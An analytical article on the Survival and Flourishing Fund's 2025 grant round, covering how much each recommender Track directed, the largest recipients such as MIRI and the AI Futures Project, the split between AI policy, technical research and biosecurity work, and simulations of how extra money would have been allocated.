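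SFF defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't determine people's life chances in ways the society could avoid. It defines a free society as one where individuals and groups can pursue their own goals without fearing arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF considers fairness and freedom compatible, and it doesn't intend either Track to support left-leaning or right-leaning politics in general.

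The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) thinks both definitions matter for AI because AI could either spread opportunity widely or help people entrench the advantages they already have, and because it makes controlling others easier. In its 2026 call for applications, SFF asked Freedom Track applicants how to avoid concentrations of authority, and Fairness Track applicants how AI could empower the disempowered.

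Applicants could flag their application for either, both or neither of the two Tracks. Recommenders on all three Tracks could evaluate every eligible application, so the flag did not restrict who could fund it.

### Who chose the grants

The table shows how much each Track directed, alongside SFF's estimates and the results for 2024, the Tracks' first year. The last column is a count from SFF's list of 88 entries.

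| Source of the recommendation | 2024 | 2025 estimate | 2025 | Entries funded in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $11.78m | $6–12m | $14.97m | 60 |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $3.29m | $2–4m | $13.99m | 71 |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2.26m | $2–4m | $1.80m | 21 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69m | none given | $3.58m | 31 |

The Freedom Track exceeded its upper estimate by about $10 million. This was most of the $14.3 million that the whole round gave beyond $20 million (both figures are calculated).

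The Survival and Flourishing Fund also divided the same money by what the applications targeted.

| Values the application targeted | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fairness nor freedom | $18.91m | 55% |
| Both | $10.71m | 31% |
| Fairness only | $3.60m | 10% |
| Freedom only | $1.11m | 3% |

The amount each Track directed does not match the amount received by applications targeting that Track. Applications that targeted only fairness received twice as much as the Fairness Track directed, so at least half of their money came from outside that Track. Applications that targeted freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million, while the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.2 million of its money went to applications that did not target freedom. SFF acknowledged that Recommenders had substantially crossed Track boundaries, making the distinctions between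 Tracks less meaningful.

A Track's total therefore shows who chose the grants but little about what they were for. The Freedom Track's four largest contributions went to MIRI, PIBBSS, a RAND research centre, and the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group in Prague. MIRI's campaign for governments to halt AI progress does not obviously fit a Track about limiting concentrated authority. Mowshowitz, who sat on the Track, described 2025 priorities that a Main Track member could also have had: preventing AI from killing everyone, influencing the AI policies of companies and governments, and backing unconventional technical research.

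The Fairness Track's grants were somewhat closer to its theme. It was the only track to fund the AI & Democracy Foundation, Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, and a collaboration between the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a Berkeley cybersecurity centre. But its largest contribution, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose work is much broader.

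### Why did the Freedom Track direct so much?

SFF doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that Tallinn's curves put a high value on the Track's judgment. The average per member was about $4.7 million in the Freedom Track, $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track (calculations).

Effort may have played a part. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a Recommender's budget in 2026 was indirectly related to the time they put in, and Mowshowitz put in long hours in 2025. But he also did so in 2024, when the Track had the same two public members, Mowshowitz and Watson, and directed only $3.29 million.

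MIRI's funding could have moved to the Freedom Track because of its ties to the Main Track, but that $1.56 million is less than a sixth of the increase. Tallinn's final adjustments could account for some of the rest. SFF returned to an estimate of $2–4 million for the Freedom Track in 2026, so it probably didn't intend the 2025 result to last.

### The largest recipients

Eight recipients had recommendations above $1 million. Together they received $11.26 million, about a third of the total, while the median entry was about $240,000 (calculations). None of the eight received anything from the Fairness Track.

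| Recipient | Work | 2024 | 2025 | Largest part of the 2025 amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts AI development and runs tabletop exercises | $505,000 | $2,035,000 | Main, 75% |
| AI Policy Institute | Polls the public on AI, lobbies and prepares for crises | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | Main, 59% |
| MIRI | Campaigns for an international halt to AI progress | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | Freedom, 97% |
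| SecureDNA | Screens DNA synthesis for dangerous sequences | $128,000 | $1,500,000 | Main, 95% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and an event venue | $513,500 | $1,311,000 | Main, 95% |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrates AI's dangerous capabilities to decision-makers | $586,000 | $1,133,000 | Main, 42% |
| RAND Technology and Security Policy Center | Studies technology and security policy | not listed | $1,022,000 | Freedom, 73% |
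| PIBBSS | Runs fellowships for new AI alignment researchers | not listed | $1,014,000 | Freedom, 99% |

A large recommendation one year is a poor guide to the next year's. The six organisations that also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results received nearly five times as much in 2025. Some of the largest recipients of 2024 received less, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, whose recommendation fell from $1,083,000 to $565,000. In the fund's list for the 2026 Main Round, Lightcone Infrastructure has a higher total, about $3.7 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz combined. MIRI, the AI Policy Institute and the RAND centre have no entries of their own, possibly because they did not apply.

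The ranking also depends on which entries count as one organisation. The Center for AI Safety ($289,000) and its Action Fund ($772,000) are listed separately. They are legally distinct because US law limits an ordinary charity's spending on political activity, and the Action Fund can lobby more freely. Together they received $1,061,000, which would put them among the largest recipients, though far below their combined $2,767,000 in 2024.

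SecureBio received $754,000 for its own work and is also the receiving charity for SecureDNA's $1,500,000. Together they would top the list with $2,254,000. Adding the $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, which Mowshowitz describes as two people doing research at MIRI, would also change MIRI's position. The Agent Foundations Field Network and the research organisation Rethink Priorities each have two entries for separate projects, so the 88 entries cover at most 86 organisations.

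### Two routes to about a million dollars

PIBBSS and FAR AI received similar amounts, $1,014,000 and $919,000, in very different ways.

| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, depended almost entirely on the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz was probably not its main supporter, because he gives training programmes low priority. In his guide for donors, he put PIBBSS in the lowest of three confidence levels. He liked some of its results but had hoped for bigger successes by then. Even low confidence is a positive assessment in the guide, so he may have directed some money to PIBBSS, but Watson or the anonymous third member probably directed much of the $1,002,000.

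No Track gave FAR AI more than $170,000. Nearly three-quarters of its money came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which suggests that many Recommenders valued it moderately and few put it at the top of their own lists. This may be partly because its work is varied enough to appeal to many Recommenders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes research on robustness, deception and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), as well as workshops and a shared office in Berkeley.

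The extra weight from FAR AI's 0.25x matching rate may also have helped. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the same rate and also got more than half its money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. But the two other recipients that chose 0.25x got little or nothing from that recommender, so the rate cannot be the whole explanation.

### What kinds of work did the round fund?

Work on AI received about $29 million, roughly 85% of the total. This estimate comes from sorting SFF's list by what each recipient mainly does. Counting only organisations that clearly concentrate on AI gives about $28 million, and adding the full amounts for organisations that do some AI work gives about $31 million.

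The estimate describes the recipients better than it describes their spending, because every grant on the list is for general support of an organisation or a named project, and recipients can change what they do with the money. The fund recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices. Mowshowitz later reported that its founder was not accepting new funding and was unsure whether the project was the best thing for him to work on.

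The largest share of the money, about $11.7 million or a third of the round, went to eighteen organisations that work mainly on AI policy, governance and advocacy (counting MIRI, the AI Policy Institute and the RAND centre). These organisations don't all want the same policies. The Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, which received $777,000, tries to influence AI policy from the political right. It employs Dean Ball, who Mowshowitz thinks was perhaps the bill's most important opponent. Mowshowitz often disagrees with Ball but ranks the foundation highly, partly because few other groups in the field can speak to Republicans in their own terms.

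Another policy group, the Effective Institutions Project, received $378,000, nearly all from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz wrote that in hindsight he would have liked to allocate it more. He blamed quirks in the matching system and his attempts to adjust his curves for them. This is direct evidence that the new pledges shifted at least one Recommender's allocations away from what he wanted.

Technical research received much less, about $4.6 million across FAR AI, the Prague group, the model-testing organisation METR and eleven smaller entries. Several of the smaller ones work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and decide. Its supporters hope to make AI systems whose behaviour people can understand from theory, instead of relying on huge networks that nobody can interpret. Mowshowitz expects most of this work to fail but thinks the possible benefit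 justifies the cost. The round also supported three researchers by name, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, with a total of $690,000.

Mowshowitz classes six of the funded organisations as "talent funnels", including PIBBSS, MATS Research and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Together they received $2.7 million. Nearly half of that came from his own Track, mostly because of its funding for PIBBSS. He doubted that the field needed many more talent funnels while so many existing organisations lacked money. He also gave the counterargument that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have large sums to donate, so the field will need more people who can use the money.

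Biosecurity was a distant second to AI. SecureBio and SecureDNA received $2.25 million. Including Panoplia Laboratories, which researches antivirals, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on AI and biological risks, brings the total to $2.88 million. The Main Track provided 97% of the money for SecureBio and SecureDNA. Mowshowitz thought SecureDNA's idea was excellent but had not had time to check whether the project could deliver it, which may be one reason the Freedom Track contributed only $77,000.

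The remaining money went to various causes. The forecasting platform Metaculus received $750,000, some of which may support AI forecasts. Ovelle Bio, the company that at least two Recommenders disendorsed, works on fertility. The recommendations also included $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which promotes longer lives, and $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war.

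### Where would more money have gone?

After the round, SFF simulated what the same Recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $15 million. Tallinn's curves for trusting each Recommender covered the first $5 million. For the other $10 million, SFF had to extrapolate, and divided the money among the Recommenders in proportion to his existing curves. SFF published a simulated amount only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the organisation's basic request.

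The table shows the six largest amounts in the $15 million scenario, followed by three of the round's largest recipients. Amounts in the second column include those in the first.

| Recipient or receiving charity | With $5m more | With $15m more |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | $580,000 | $780,000 |
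| FAR AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $360,000 | $510,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| MIRI | $30,000 | $160,000 |

Most of the organisations that did best in the round were not the ones that would have gained most from a larger budget. The AI Futures Project and MIRI, first and third in the round, would have received only $50,000 of the next $5 million between them, and PIBBSS does not appear among the recipients. Presumably, supporters of these organisations had already given them most of the money they thought the organisations could use well. This fits Mowshowitz's guide, which describes the AI Futures Project as comfortably funded for the medium term by private donations and its SFF grant.

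More than a quarter of the first $5 million would have gone through SecureBio and Manifold for Charity, which runs the grant-making site Manifund. Manifold for Charity and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received nothing in the round itself, so they must have been just below the cut-off.

Most of METR's gain, by contrast, comes after the first $5 million. That part is less certain because it relies on SFF's extrapolation of how Tallinn would have divided a much larger budget. METR's recommendation was far larger in 2026, at $2.2 million, including a $1.43 million Matching Pledge. But different Recommenders made that decision, and METR was seeking money again after an earlier period of large donations.

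Other donors could use the simulation as a guide to what these twelve people would have funded next, but it could not reflect money that arrived later from elsewhere. For example, FAR AI's $250,000 share of the first $5 million was less than 1% of the commitments it reported for 2025.
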